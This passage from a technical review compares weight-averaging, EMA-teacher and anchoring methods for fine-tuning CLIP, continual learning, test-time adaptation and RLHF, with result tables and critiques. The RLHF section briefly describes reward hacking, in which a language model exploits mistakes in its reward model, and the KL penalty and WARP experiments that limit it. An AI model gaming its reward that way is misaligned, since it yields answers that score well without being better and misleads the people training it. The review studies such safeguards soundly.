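*Model soups* (2022) replaced θ0 in the average with more fine-tuned models. Developers who try many settings normally keep only the model with the best validation score. A soup instead averages the models' weights and runs as fast as a single model. The uniform version averages all the models. The greedy version sorts them by validation accuracy and adds them one at a time, keeping each only if it raises the accuracy of the averaged model. A soup of very large ViT-G networks reached 90.94% on ImageNet,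 a record in 2022. In later tests by Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, a soup of five CLIP models had a mean accuracy of 60.0% on four shifted sets, against 56.5% for a single fine-tuned model and 59.1% for CLIP without fine-tuning.

Five full training runs are expensive. Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, observed that fine-tuned models do better the closer their weights lie to the centre of all such models, and they estimated that centre from only two runs. For each layer, let φ be the angle between the two runs' movements away from θ0. The merged layer is

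t × (θ1 + θ2)/2 + (1 − t) × θ0, with t = 2 cos φ / (1 + cos φ)

The movement that the two runs share probably leads towards the centre, while the rest is mostly chance. If both runs moved in the same direction, φ is 0 and t is 1, so no θ0 is mixed back in. At 60 degrees, t is ⅔ and θ0 gets a third of the weight. The formula assumes that runs scatter randomly around their centre. Unlike interpolation, it needs no validation data to set how much of θ0 to keep.

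### CaRot and TRACER with ViT-B/16

In their 2026 experiments with TRACER, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues compared most of these methods under one recipe, training each for ten epochs with AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and repeating every run with three random seeds. CaRot and TRACER both train the student to match a moving teacher's outputs, but their teachers average the student's history differently. FLYP continues CLIP's contrastive training with class captions, and Lipsum-FT penalises changes in how the image network responds to random texts.

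| Method | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifted sets (%) | Average without ImageNet-V2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 68.33 | 58.39 | 57.5 |
| Last layer first, then everything | 82.44 | 59.91 | 56.7 |
| FLYP | 82.72 | 59.45 | 56.1 |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.32 | 61.03 | 57.9 |
| CaRot | 83.15 | 62.54 | 59.7 |
| TRACER | 82.76 | 64.07 | 61.6 |

When ImageNet-V2 is excluded, two of the five fine-tuning methods score below CLIP without fine-tuning, Lipsum-FT is almost level with it, and only the two methods with a moving teacher are clearly ahead. CaRot's average agrees with the 62.55% that Oh and colleagues reported for it.

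TRACER's lead over CaRot is 1.5 points, about ten times the spread between seeds. It is largest on ImageNet-A (3.4 points) and practically zero on ImageNet-V2. TRACER scores 0.4 points lower than CaRot on ImageNet, but the sweep of its distillation strength is evidence against the explanation that part of the lead comes from holding the student closer to θ0. At half the usual strength, TRACER matches CaRot's 83.16% on ImageNet and still averages 63.70% under shift.

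Plain fine-tuning appears only in a second comparison, which leaves out ObjectNet and averages over four shifted sets. Most methods have higher averages in this comparison than in the first, because ObjectNet is one of the harder sets.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | Average of four shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 68.33 | 59.46 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.83 | 57.08 |
| L2-SP | 82.87 | 57.34 |
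| Model Stock | 84.07 | 62.40 |
| CaRot | 83.16 | 64.03 |
| TRACER | 82.76 | 65.46 |

Plain fine-tuning raises ImageNet accuracy by 14.5 points but leaves accuracy under distribution shift 2.4 points below that of the original CLIP model. The loss is concentrated in ImageNet-A, where accuracy drops from 49.95% to 39.23%, and ImageNet-R, where it drops from 77.71% to 68.53%. L2-SP, which penalises distance from the pre-trained weights θ0, recovers almost none of this loss, though a stronger penalty might have recovered more. Model Stock has the highest ImageNet accuracy of the twelve entries in the full comparison, but it is still 5.9 points below the original CLIP model on ImageNet-R.

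Small differences between the two comparisons deserve caution, because training the last layer first scores 49.28% on ImageNet-A in one and 46.32% in the other, although the method and network are nominally the same.

The paper's training-time comparison understates the advantage of CaRot and TRACER because it lists a four-set average for plain fine-tuning (57.08%) beside five-set averages for the other two. On the four-set average, CaRot gains 7.0 points over plain fine-tuning and TRACER gains 8.4. On an Nvidia H100 processor, an epoch took about 16 minutes for plain fine-tuning, 22 for TRACER and 29 for CaRot.

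### A smaller and a larger network

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with CLIP's ResNet-50 and the larger ViT-L/14. The table gives averages over all five shifted sets, in percent. The team did not publish this average for plain fine-tuning with ViT-B/16.

| Image network | CLIP without fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | CaRot | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 42.52 | 41.97 | 42.71 | 42.73 |
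| ViT-B/16 | 58.39 | – | 62.54 | 64.07 |
| ViT-L/14 | 70.93 | 64.11 | 74.13 | 75.32 |

Plain fine-tuning does the most harm to ViT-L/14, the largest network, and TRACER more than reverses it. TRACER leads CaRot by 1.2 points but scores 0.7 points lower on ImageNet.

With ResNet-50, TRACER's average accuracy is 0.02 points higher than CaRot's and 0.21 points higher than untouched CLIP's. Without ImageNet-V2, TRACER averages 37.0%, below untouched CLIP's 39.9%. On ImageNet-R, TRACER scores 51.54% and untouched CLIP 60.72%, so the teacher failed to preserve knowledge that θ0 had. A possible cause is batch normalisation, which only the ResNet-50 uses and which Morales-Brotons and colleagues found can harm averaged weights. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their claim of consistent gains across three networks holds for the averages, but the ResNet-50 gain is too small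 to matter.

### Calibration

A model that is wrong under shift does less harm if its stated confidence is low. The expected calibration error used in the CaRot ablations is a sum over groups of predictions with similar confidence:

ECE = Σ (size of group / number of images) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model classifies 60% of images with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70% of those right, and classifies the rest with a confidence of 0.5 and gets half right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × |0.9 − 0.7| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.5| = 0.12.

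Oh and colleagues designed CaRot after noticing that earlier robust methods improved accuracy under shift but left models worse calibrated than CLIP before fine-tuning. The TRACER experiments confirm this pattern. The table gives the average calibration error over the five shifted sets (lower is better).

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.071 |
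| Last layer first, then everything | 0.327 | 0.147 | 0.204 |
| FLYP | 0.213 | 0.184 | 0.147 |
| CaRot | 0.211 | 0.079 | 0.074 |
| TRACER | 0.181 | 0.073 | 0.073 |

With the two transformers, CaRot and TRACER restore calibration to about the level of CLIP before fine-tuning. With ResNet-50, every fine-tuned model is much more overconfident than the original.

TRACER's apparent advantage over CaRot with ResNet-50 is doubtful. CaRot's published errors on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch are both exactly 0.3435, which looks like a copying mistake. These two values raise CaRot's average. On the other four sets, the average error is 0.178 for CaRot and 0.182 for TRACER.

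### A less favourable study

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues reported in October 2025 that none of the robust fine-tuning methods they considered beat zero-shot CLIP under distribution shift. This contradicts the TRACER results less than it seems to, because the claim describes a preliminary experiment in which they fine-tuned on DomainNet's sketches and tested on its photographs, paintings and clip art. Zero-shot CLIP scored 72.8%, and the best of the seven methods, which trains a fixed random tenth of the weights, scored 72.0%. CaRot, which they added later, scored 73.7%.

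Their ImageNet results also use CLIP's ViT-B/16, and the table shows averages over the four shifted sets other than ObjectNet. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | Average of four shifted sets (%) | Average without ImageNet-V2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 68.2 | 59.1 | 58.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 83.7 | 56.5 | 50.7 |
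| Equal average of one run's steps | 83.7 | 56.5 | 50.6 |
| Soup of five models | 84.4 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| LoRA | 83.7 | 59.9 | 55.2 |
| GMixout | 82.8 | 60.7 | 56.4 |

Three of these methods beat CLIP without fine-tuning on the four-set average, but none of the three does when ImageNet-V2 is excluded. On the other three sets, CaRot averages 60.7% and TRACER 62.6% in the 2026 experiments, against 58.6% for CLIP without fine-tuning.

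Both studies used ViT-B/16, and their scores for untouched CLIP and plain fine-tuning differ by less than a point, so the network does not explain the gap between them. The ImageNet comparison by Aminbeidokhti and colleagues did not include CaRot and predates TRACER. Both of those methods also train CLIP's text network, whereas Aminbeidokhti and colleagues trained the image network with a classifier initialised from the captions. They also chose each method's learning rate from four values, a factor of ten apart, by accuracy on familiar data, while Asadollahzadeh and colleagues used one small rate for all methods.

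The dataset has a larger effect. CaRot beats CLIP without fine-tuning by 4.6 points on the four ImageNet shifts but by only 1.2 points on DomainNet (71.3% against 70.1%), where each run trains on a single style. On iWildCam it scores 31.2, far above CLIP's 12.7 but below plain fine-tuning's 36.4. CLIPood, which is close to the top on DomainBed, scores about the same as plain fine-tuning on this version of DomainNet (61.6% against 61.5%).

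GMixout, the paper's own method, is directly relevant to EMA teachers because its anchor moves during training. It builds on Mixout, a 2019 technique that at each step replaces a random share of the weights with their pre-trained values. GMixout trains a random tenth of the weights for an episode of, say, 100 steps. It then sets the anchor to the average of the old anchor and the new weights, and starts the next episode from there with a new random tenth. Because every episode starts from the anchor, the anchor always equals the pre-trained weights θ0 plus half the total movement over all episodes so far. The contribution of θ0 therefore doesn't shrink over time, as it does in an ordinary EMA teacher.

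On the DomainNet sketch task, the full method reached 75.3% and ordinary Mixout 69.8%. The same moving anchor with all weights trainable reached 68.3%, better than plain fine-tuning (62.4%) but worse than CLIP without fine-tuning. Most of the protection therefore came from training few weights at a time, and the moving anchor added to it.

Simple averaging along one run did not improve robustness on ImageNet or DomainNet in this study, although it gave steady gains on DomainBed. The averaged model's results with smaller training sets look unreliable. With 50 images per class, it matches plain fine-tuning on ImageNet (74.7%) but scores two points lower on ImageNet-V2 and 19 points higher on ImageNet-R. The two columns may come from different copies of the weights.

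When Aminbeidokhti and colleagues extended ImageNet training from 10 to 30 epochs, average accuracy under distribution shift fell from 60.7% to 60.1% for GMixout and from 54.4% to 50.8% for Mixout. They also froze the fine-tuned networks and tested them on five unrelated tasks, such as recognising flowers and food. The original CLIP averaged 75.4%, LoRA 71.4% and GMixout 69.7% after ten epochs. A method can thus do well on ImageNet's shifted test sets while losing general ability that those sets do not measure.

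### Choosing the strength without seeing the shift

As with GESTUR's λ, in-distribution accuracy is a biased guide to how strongly to regularise towards θ0. In TRACER's sweep of distillation strength, ImageNet accuracy peaks at 0.2, whereas average accuracy under shift peaks at 1.5. Choosing the strength by ImageNet accuracy alone would lose 1.4 points under shift, nearly all of TRACER's lead over CaRot.

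In *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models*, Ypsilantis, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned SigLIP and TIPS, two image-text models related to CLIP, for retrieval. In this task, a network must find other pictures of the same product, car or species among many similar ones. They used two penalties during fine-tuning. One is L2-SP, and the other keeps the network's outputs on unrelated ImageNet pictures close to those of the original model.

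They chose the strengths of both penalties with a validation score that averages retrieval on held-out images of the new domain and retrieval on held-out ImageNet images. They report that if they had used only the new-domain score, the best strength for the output penalty would have been zero. The chosen strengths varied up to a hundredfold between datasets, so a fixed default would not have worked.

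The table shows results for SigLIP after fine-tuning on online product pictures. The first two columns give a retrieval score that rises when more of the 20 nearest images are correct. The third gives the percentage of first matches between pictures and captions that are correct.

| Method | Products | Other image domains | Pictures and captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP without fine-tuning | 45.9 | 50.9 | 68.4 |
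| Plain fine-tuning | 76.9 | 44.9 | 55.7 |
| L2-SP only | 74.7 | 47.9 | 60.8 |
| Interpolation, α = 0.5 | 65.4 | 50.8 | 66.8 |
| Output penalty only | 75.9 | 50.7 | 66.6 |
| Both penalties | 75.8 | 50.8 | 67.5 |

With the combined score, using both penalties lowers the product score by about one point and preserves nearly all performance on the other domains. The comparison is unfair to interpolation, because its α was fixed at 0.5 while the other methods had tuned strengths. A larger α would probably have recovered much of the product score. ImageNet also supplies the penalty's images, makes up half of the validation score and serves as a test domain. The other test domains, such as food and clothing, do not have this overlap.

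The idea applies to ImageNet fine-tuning only if the extra validation set is not ImageNet, and TRACER's published sweep shows how much the set must differ from it. The table applies the equal-weight rule to the sweep's scores, and its last column includes the extra set.

| Validation data | Strength chosen | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 0.2 | 83.29 | 62.67 |
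| ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 | 0.3 | 83.28 | 63.19 |
| ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch | 0.5 | 83.16 | 63.70 |
| ImageNet and ImageNet-R | 1.0 | 82.70 | 64.10 |
| The five shifted sets | 1.5 | 82.27 | 64.12 |

Adding ImageNet-V2 hardly helps, because models specialised to ImageNet also do well on it. ImageNet-R leads to almost the best possible setting, and the average over the other four sets also rises, from 59.1% to 60.2%. A developer would need some labelled data that differ clearly from the training set, but the data need not match the conditions in which the model will be used.

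*Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (Roschkowski, 2025) studies adapting a frozen CLIP or DINOv2 with 2 to 16 labelled images per class, by training a small network, called an adapter, on top. If x is the frozen network's features and a is the adapter's output, the classifier uses x + r × a, rescaled to length 1. The residual ratio r acts like α, since a small r keeps the model close to the original. Roschkowski trained several adapters with randomly chosen settings and averaged their outputs. The average was more accurate than the individual adapters, was more robust on shifted versions of ImageNet, and depended much less on r, so a poor choice of r did less harm. The adapters can also be merged into a single larger one to avoid running each one separately.

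## Experiments with task sequences and drifting test data

The benchmarks discussed so far fine-tune a model once. Many models continue to learn after that, either from a sequence of labelled tasks or from unlabelled data they receive in deployment. This continued training is harder for an EMA teacher because the share of θ0 in its weights shrinks with every update. A network trained on tasks in sequence also tends to get worse at the earlier ones, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

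### A fast and a slow average: CLS-ER

Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2022), in *Learning Fast, Learning Slow*, kept two averaged copies of the student. The fast copy follows the student closely and does well on recent tasks, while the slow copy changes less and retains what was learned on older ones. Their method, CLS-ER, also stores a small sample of old examples and replays some of them in every batch. Every example seen so far is equally likely to be in the store.

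For each replayed example, the program chooses the copy that gives the correct class a higher probability. The loss is the ordinary classification error on new and replayed examples, plus λ times the squared difference between the student's and the chosen copy's outputs on the replayed examples.

The program updates each copy with probability r at each step, so on average a copy keeps a share 1 − r(1 − m) of its weights. With m = 0.999 and r = 0.1, that share is 0.9999, and the half-life rises from 693 steps to about 6,900.

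The table gives accuracy over all classes after the last task, with 200 stored examples. The CIFAR-10 sequence has five tasks of two classes, and the Tiny-ImageNet sequence has ten tasks of 20 classes.

| Model | CIFAR-10 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training, one task after another | 19.6 | 7.9 |
| Replay without averaging | 44.8 | 8.5 |
| Replay with one averaged copy | 61.9 | 17.7 |
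| CLS-ER, student | 50.1 | 10.0 |
| CLS-ER, fast copy | 62.7 | 17.2 |
| CLS-ER, slow copy | 66.2 | 23.5 |
| All tasks trained together | 92.2 | 60.0 |

The student gains little from its teachers. Most of the benefit comes from using the slow copy as the final model, which scores 16 points higher than the student on CIFAR-10. A second slow copy adds 4 to 6 points here, but only 1 to 2 when the store holds 5,120 examples. The comparison with replay is less exact because the replay scores come from an earlier paper that trained longer on Tiny-ImageNet.

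The EMA teacher remembers old classes better than the student but learns new ones more slowly. In a CIFAR-10 run with 500 stored examples, the teacher scored 46% on the newest classes after the fourth task, against 98% for the student. After the fifth task, it scored 78% on the oldest classes, against 51% for the student.

*TriRE* (2023) uses a single averaged copy of the model and reports better results than the one-copy version of CLS-ER on three datasets. TriRE also restricts which weights each task may change, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of averaging.

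None of the networks in the CLS-ER experiments started from pre-trained weights, so θ0 held no broad knowledge to lose. The averaged copies of the weights helped preserve performance on earlier tasks, as did the stored examples.

### Data in instalments: KC-EMA

*Decision Boundary-aware Knowledge Consolidation Generates Better Instance-Incremental Learner* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that receives new examples of the same classes in instalments and cannot revisit earlier examples. In a factory's defect detector, for example, the categories of defect stay fixed while their appearance changes.

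The student's target for each new image is the mean of the correct label and the teacher's prediction. The formula also includes a temperature, but as printed it cancels out. The program also trains the student to match the teacher on the same images with strong random noise added. The noise pushes images towards the borders between classes, where the teacher's predictions reflect what it learned from data that are no longer available.

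The averaging, called KC-EMA, waits for the student to learn. For each instalment, the student trains alone for ten epochs. After that, the teacher takes in a share of the student every five epochs, with the decay

m = min(0.99, 1 − e/(e + 500))

where e is the epoch. The decay falls from 0.971 at epoch 15 to 0.893 at epoch 60, the end of the instalment. Multiplying these decays together shows that the teacher keeps about half of its old weights. But each instalment halves the share again, so after ten of them the original weights make up well under 1% of the teacher.

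Nie and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on half of CIFAR-100, then added the other half in ten parts. They did the same with 100 ImageNet classes. The last column gives the change in accuracy on the first half's training images.

| Data and method | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Change on old data (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, plain fine-tuning | 64.3 | 64.5 | −9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, KC-EMA method | 64.3 | 69.3 | −1.9 |
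| CIFAR-100, retraining on everything | 64.3 | 71.4 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-100, plain fine-tuning | 71.5 | 68.7 | −15.4 |
| ImageNet-100, KC-EMA method | 71.5 | 73.9 | −5.8 |
| ImageNet-100, retraining on everything | 71.5 | 78.2 | +1.1 |

The method achieves about 70% of the gain from full retraining on CIFAR-100 and about 35% on ImageNet-100. The teacher is the final model.

When Nie and colleagues averaged after every training step instead, the teacher quickly became a copy of the student and never outperformed it. Averaging once per epoch worked better, and the delayed schedule worked best. As with CaRot, a step-by-step average with a decay much closer to 1 might have kept the same memory of earlier weights.

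Their theoretical argument for the schedule does not hold in general. They reason that if the old weights minimise the old error and the student's weights minimise the new error, the average of the two is close to a minimum of the summed error. But for a single weight w, with an old error of w² and a new error of 3(w − 2)², the minima are at 0 and 2, and the gradient of the sum halfway between them is 2 − 6 = −4, which is far from zero. The averaged model works because the two sets of weights are close and the student already does fairly well on both kinds of data.

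Errors also build up over longer sequences. In a test where each instalment of data brought new subtypes of familiar classes, forgetting was almost zero with four instalments, 2.2 points with eight and 8.7 with fifteen. A competing method designed for this setting lost only 3.5 points with fifteen. Nie and colleagues recommend full retraining after a series of instalments.

### CLIP over eleven tasks: ZSCL

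Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) come closest to the main question in *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*, because they started from CLIP and measured how its zero-shot ability changed. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on eleven datasets in a row, including aircraft, textures, handwritten digits and cars, with 1,000 steps for each. Before each task, they tested the model on all the tasks it had not yet learned.

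Plain training reduced accuracy on these future tasks from 69.4% to 44.6%. On cars, the tenth task, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 20.5% before training on that task began.

Their method, ZSCL, combines three safeguards.

- A frozen copy of the original CLIP serves as the teacher. The student must match its image-caption similarities on 100,000 ImageNet pictures, which need no labels.
- A penalty of the same form as L2-SP limits how far the student moves.
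- The program keeps an equally weighted running average of the student's weights, including θ0, sampled at regular intervals.

| Method | Tasks not yet learned (%) | All eleven tasks at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 69.4 | 65.3 |
| Plain training in sequence | 44.6 | 77.3 |
| Weight interpolation | 52.3 | 77.7 |
| Frozen teacher | 58.9 | 83.8 |
| Frozen teacher and running average | 62.2 | 84.5 |
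| Frozen teacher and weight penalty | 67.6 | 83.2 |
| All three (ZSCL) | 68.1 | 83.6 |

The running average adds 3.3 points on future tasks when used with only the frozen teacher, and 0.5 when the weight penalty is also used. The penalty gives more protection but slightly lowers accuracy on the learned tasks. Fine-tuning a fresh CLIP separately for each task averages 89.2%, so even ZSCL loses about 5.6 points by forgetting or failing to learn. A second ordering of the tasks gave similar results, with 64.2% on future tasks against 65.4% for untouched CLIP.

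Zheng and colleagues also varied the teacher while keeping the rest of the distillation the same. With the original CLIP as teacher, the student scored 56.8% on future tasks and 83.0% at the end. With the model from the end of the previous task as teacher, the scores fell to 53.9% and 80.7%, because each new teacher passed on the damage from the last task. The fixed teacher therefore helped the student learn as well as retain earlier knowledge. They did not try an EMA teacher, which would fall between these two. With a decay of 0.999, the weight of θ0 in the average would be about 0.002% after the 11,000 steps.

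Distilling on the current task's own images preserved performance on future tasks equally well (56.7%) but gave a lower final accuracy, at 80.2%.

### Learning from unlabelled test data: CoTTA

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model during use with unlabelled data, such as images from a vehicle's camera as conditions change from fog to darkness to rain. TENT (2020) adjusts the network's normalisation layers to make its predictions more confident. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) proposed CoTTA, which uses a student and an EMA teacher to adapt to conditions that keep changing.

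1. Both copies start as θ0.
2. The teacher predicts the classes of a new batch of test images. If θ0 has low confidence on the batch, the program averages the teacher's predictions over many altered versions of each image.
3. This prediction is the system's answer and also the student's training target.
4. The teacher's weights move by the averaging rule with m = 0.999.
5. The program picks a small random share p of the student's weights, 1% or 0.1% depending on the dataset, and sets them back to their values in θ0.

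The last step is necessary because averaging removes only some kinds of error. If a few odd images push the student in random directions, the average cancels most of the effect. But if the teacher labels buses in fog as trams, the student learns this error from every foggy batch. The average passes it to the teacher about a thousand steps later, and the teacher then labels buses as trams with more confidence. Tarvainen and Valpola described this confirmation bias, but their experiments included labelled images that limited it, whereas here there are no correct labels to interrupt the loop.

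Random resets limit the drift. Suppose the student's weights move by d at every step in the same direction. Just after a reset step, the expected distance x from θ0 satisfies x = (1 − p)(x + d), so it settles at

x = d × (1 − p)/p

If each step moves a weight by d in the same direction and then resets it to its pre-trained value θ0 with probability p, its expected distance from θ0 levels off at (1 − p)d/p. This is 99d for p = 0.01 and 999d for p = 0.001. Without resets, the distance keeps growing. On average, a random reset moves each weight a fraction p of the way back to θ0, so it acts like the L2-SP pull but in rare jumps instead of continuously.

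### Long runs and collapse

Even a bounded distance from the pre-trained weights θ0 may be too large to preserve accuracy. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test that drifts gradually from one image corruption to another over millions of images. CoTTA and all but one of the other adaptation methods tested ended up less accurate than the unadapted original network. The exception, EATA, skips unreliable images and penalises moving the weights that matter most to the original task away from θ0. The paper's baseline resets the whole model to θ0 every 1,000 steps, and it matched or beat the more elaborate methods.

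More recent results for CLIP show that errors can come to dominate even when the test data has only one kind of corruption. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tests CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images with 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog. One of the methods it compares against, RoTTA (2023), uses an EMA teacher. The table gives accuracy in percent.

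| Method | ImageNet, Gaussian noise | ImageNet, all 15 | CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | CIFAR-10, all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 11.1 | 24.5 | 37.9 | 61.2 |
| TENT | 5.2 | 25.2 | 15.4 | 61.9 |
| RoTTA | 11.4 | 24.7 | 39.2 | 61.9 |
| SubTTA | 21.2 | 32.2 | 60.2 | 76.3 |

TENT raises accuracy where CLIP is already fairly good, for instance from 84.4% to 89.8% on brightened CIFAR-10 pictures, but more than halves it under Gaussian noise. Its average accuracy doesn't show this difference. RoTTA avoids the collapse but hardly improves on unadapted CLIP. Its slow teacher may prevent the collapse mainly by limiting how much the model changes, although RoTTA differs from TENT in other ways too. SubTTA, the method of Zeng and colleagues, has no teacher model. It first aligns the main directions of the image embeddings with those of the class captions, then trains on its own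 predictions, which are more often right by then.

### An EMA teacher for CLIP: UnInfo

*Uniformity First* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami, 2025) uses a teacher to address the same weakness. In its tests, an open copy of CLIP correctly classified 67.0% of ordinary ImageNet images but only 23.1% of corrupted ones. Averaging 80 caption templates raised accuracy on the corrupted images to 24.0%, and naming the corruption in the caption lowered it to 22.7%. A model trained on its own predictions for these images would therefore learn from labels that are wrong about three times in four.

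Corruption makes the image embeddings bunch together, so they carry less information about the picture. UnInfo adds a loss term that spreads the embeddings out, and prioritises this term over confidence while the embeddings are still poor. A second copy of the model, the teacher, supplies targets that stabilise the student.

UnInfo trains only LoRA matrices, and its teacher is an EMA of those matrices. Adachi and colleagues report better accuracy under many types of corruption. Deleting the matrices restores the original weights θ0 exactly, so a full reset is easy. However, the starting point's contribution to the teacher's average still shrinks over time, so freezing the original weights does not prevent drift by itself.

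### Resets, Beta weights and frozen anchors

The table roughly compares ways to retain θ0, using the same idealised student, which moves by d at every step. It gives the averaged model's distance from θ0 in multiples of d, calculated from the update rules rather than measured.

| Method | After 5,000 steps | After 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| EMA, m = 0.999 | 4,000 | 99,000 |
| Beta average, β = 0.5 | 2,500 | 50,000 |
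| EMA with random resets, p = 0.001 | 960 | 1,000 |
| EMA with a full reset every 1,000 steps | at most 370 | at most 370 |

The Beta average halves the drift but does not stop it. Developers also cannot compute its weights for a stream of unknown length, such as images from a camera that may run for years. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues tested their Beta-weighted teacher only on single fine-tuning runs, where neither problem arises.

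Pulling the student towards θ0 by a fixed 0.1% per step would keep it about as close to θ0 as the random resets do. A frozen teacher that supplies outputs, as in ZSCL, does not limit the weights in this way, but it is unaffected by the student's mistakes. The frozen teacher cannot help where θ0 was already wrong, as on heavily corrupted images.

Resets suit unlabelled streams because the model can discard its adaptation to past conditions, such as fog. In a sequence of labelled tasks, a full reset would erase what the model had learned from them. Zheng and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they interpolated weights during the sequence. Mixing with the original CLIP weights kept removing what the model had just learned. Mixing with the weights from the previous task worked better, although the original CLIP was the better teacher.

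## Experiments with language models

Developers usually adapt a pre-trained language model in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second network, the reward model, on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to write answers the reward model scores highly. The language model is the student, although this literature calls it the policy.

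Training on the reward alone can erode general abilities. It can also lead the student to exploit mistakes in the reward model, which is known as reward hacking. The usual safeguard subtracts a penalty from each answer's reward:

reward − β × log(student's probability of the answer / anchor's probability of the answer)

Averaged over the student's answers, the penalty is β times the KL divergence between student and anchor. With β = 0.1, an answer that is 100 times as likely under the student as under the anchor loses 0.46 points. The anchor is normally a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. Like L2-SP's anchor in image models, it stays fixed, but it constrains the student's outputs rather than its weights, and its own weights have already moved away from the pre-trained weights θ0. Because the anchor is fixed, training has to trade off a higher reward against a greater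 distance from it.

### Restarting from the average: Elastic Reset

Elastic Reset, a method from 2023, uses an EMA of the student as a place to restart. Reinforcement learning runs as usual, and at regular intervals the program makes two replacements:

student ← EMA

EMA ← initial model

The student loses its most recent changes but keeps a smoothed version of the older ones. It reached higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps on a small translation task, a mock sentiment task with film reviews, and a technical question-answering chatbot built on LLaMA-7B.

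Under the update rules, resets limit drift only if the EMA's memory is about as long as the interval between resets. Suppose the student moves by d at every step in one direction and the EMA has a decay of 0.999. With a reset every 700 steps, the student's distance from the initial model just after a reset would level off at about 400d. With a reset every 5,000 steps, the initial model would have almost no weight left in the EMA by each reset, and the distance would level off at about 600,000d.

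### An averaged anchor: WARP

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret et al., 2024) keeps the KL penalty but lets its anchor follow the student. Each round has three stages.

1. Two copies of the model train separately on the same prompts in different orders. The anchor of each copy is its own EMA, updated at every step by anchor ← 0.99 × anchor + 0.01 × student.
2. The program merges the two students, not their EMAs. The students' movements away from the starting weights are almost at right angles, so a plain average would shorten the movement by about 30%. WARP uses spherical interpolation, which preserves its length.
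3. The program moves the merged model back towards the starting weights, usually keeping 70% of the start and 30% of the merged model. The result is the starting point for the next round.

Ramé and colleagues also tried Model Stock's formula for how much of the starting weights to keep, but it failed. The formula gives the fine-tuned weights a share of zero when the changes from separate fine-tuning runs are at right angles to each other.

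They argue that the EMA anchor ties the student firmly to the initial model at first, then relaxes the constraint automatically while keeping essential information from it. The algebra supports the claim that the constraint relaxes, but gives little support to the claim that the anchor keeps this information. With a decay of 0.99, the initial weights' share of the anchor is 0.004% after 1,000 steps, and the first round lasts 9,000. From then on, the anchor follows a steadily moving student about 99 steps behind, so the penalty limits how fast the student changes but hardly limits how far it moves from the initial model. The third stage does more than the anchor to preserve the initial model.

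In one experiment, Ramé and colleagues varied only the anchor and β while training Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. Without a penalty, the KL divergence from the initial model reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, largely through reward hacking. Training with a fixed anchor and β = 0.1 stalled at a reward of about −0.62. With β = 0.01, it matched the moving anchor while the divergence was small, then stalled at about −0.46. Overall, the moving anchor gave the best reward at a given divergence. Ramé and colleagues give the decay as 0.9 for this experiment, not 0.99, which would shorten the anchor's lag to nine steps. They concede that the reward model accurately approximates human preferences only near the initial model, so a higher reward far from it is weak evidence of better answers.

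Side-by-side comparisons with other models show how much the moving anchor helps. The score is positive when raters prefer the model under test, with 0.5 for "slightly better" and 1 for "better".

| Model | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, as released | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Moving anchor only | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, one round | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, three rounds | 0.26 | 0.18 |

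The moving anchor alone only equalled the released Gemma, and the gain came from merging and repeating the rounds. After three rounds, WARP also beat the released Gemma on six tests of general ability, including school mathematics (66.8% against 55.6%) and the broad knowledge test MMLU (57.6% against 56.4%). These scores show no sign of forgetting, but they are for the complete method, and the comparison does not include the model from before reinforcement learning.

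Two other methods use averaging differently. Chegini et al. (2024), in *Model Soup for Better RLHF*, average the weights of several models and use the result as the reference in the penalty, arguing that a more robust reference lets the student move further safely. They report higher rewards and better out-of-distribution generalisation than PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm, with three models of 2 to 7 billion weights. Lin et al. (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, average models with a different mixing ratio for each layer, searching for ratios that keep the gains of RLHF while losing as few other abilities as possible.

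### A reference that moves quickly: TR-DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model. It trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and compares the student with a reference model. Let a model's margin be the log-probability it gives the preferred answer minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(β × (student's margin − reference's margin))

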